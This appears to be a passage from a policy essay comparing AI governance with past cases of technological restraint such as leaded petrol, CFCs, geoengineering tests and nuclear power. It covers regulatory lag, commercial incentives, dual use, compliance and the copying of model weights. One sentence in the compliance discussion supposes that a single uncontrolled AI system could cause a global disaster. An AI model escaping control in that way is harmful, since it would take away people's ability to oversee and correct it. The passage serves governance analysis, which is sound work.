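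It is also hard to know what would have happened without the warning or the rule. Some abandoned technologies were not very good. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than petrol at storing energy. If batteries were the real reason, the case is not evidence that people can choose a different path. Even the end of leaded petrol can't be credited entirely to health rules, because catalytic converters would have forced oil companies to sell some unleaded fuel anyway. Oxford Lead Symposium material records that the EPA wanted a health rule as well, in case engineers invented a converter that tolerated lead.

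Harrison's figures depend on the same kind of guess. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a geoengineering test that more than 50 campaign groups had opposed. The lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent, so Harrison credits protest with only 10 to 30 points in this case. If the scientist was being diplomatic, the true figure could be much higher, and further research into the case is unlikely to settle the question.

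### Where AI differs

AI is developing much faster than anything in the table. The quickest lasting rules took around two years. If METR's doubling time held for that long, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold before a rule took effect. A rule written for the model that caused the alarm could be out of date by then. This is a reason to prefer rules that regulators can tighten without starting again, as members of the Montreal Protocol could.

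A company that sells AI also collects much of the benefit itself, whereas the gains from geoengineering or faster vaccine trials would have gone to society as a whole. In 2023 Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and the gains forgone in past cases looked large by comparison. Anthropic's computing commitments alone are now more than seven times that figure. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything. AI earns money at every step, so a company that stops early gives up present sales as well as future ones.

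CFCs and thalidomide had a limited number of uses, which regulators could deal with one at a time. But people use the same AI model for medicine, software and cyberattacks. Korzekwa notes that inspectors would also recognise a half-built nuclear plant more easily than a dangerous training run. A rule on AI broad enough to be hard to avoid would therefore restrict a lot of harmless work.

Limits on AI could also require fuller compliance than past limits did. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, and damage to the ozone layer grew with total emissions, so the layer could survive a few illegal factories. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a global disaster, an agreement that 99% of developers kept might still fail. Nobody knows whether one system could do this. If most of the danger comes from many smaller accidents and attacks, partial compliance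 would be much more useful.

AI resembles two of Vermeer's analogues. Governments can track the chips that train a frontier model, as they tracked nuclear material, but the trained model is a file that can be copied. Once its developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, the model spreads as encryption software did, and export controls come too late to stop it.

Until then, though, AI is easier to withdraw than most of these technologies were. Lead from petrol is still in the soil, but Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for every customer in one night.
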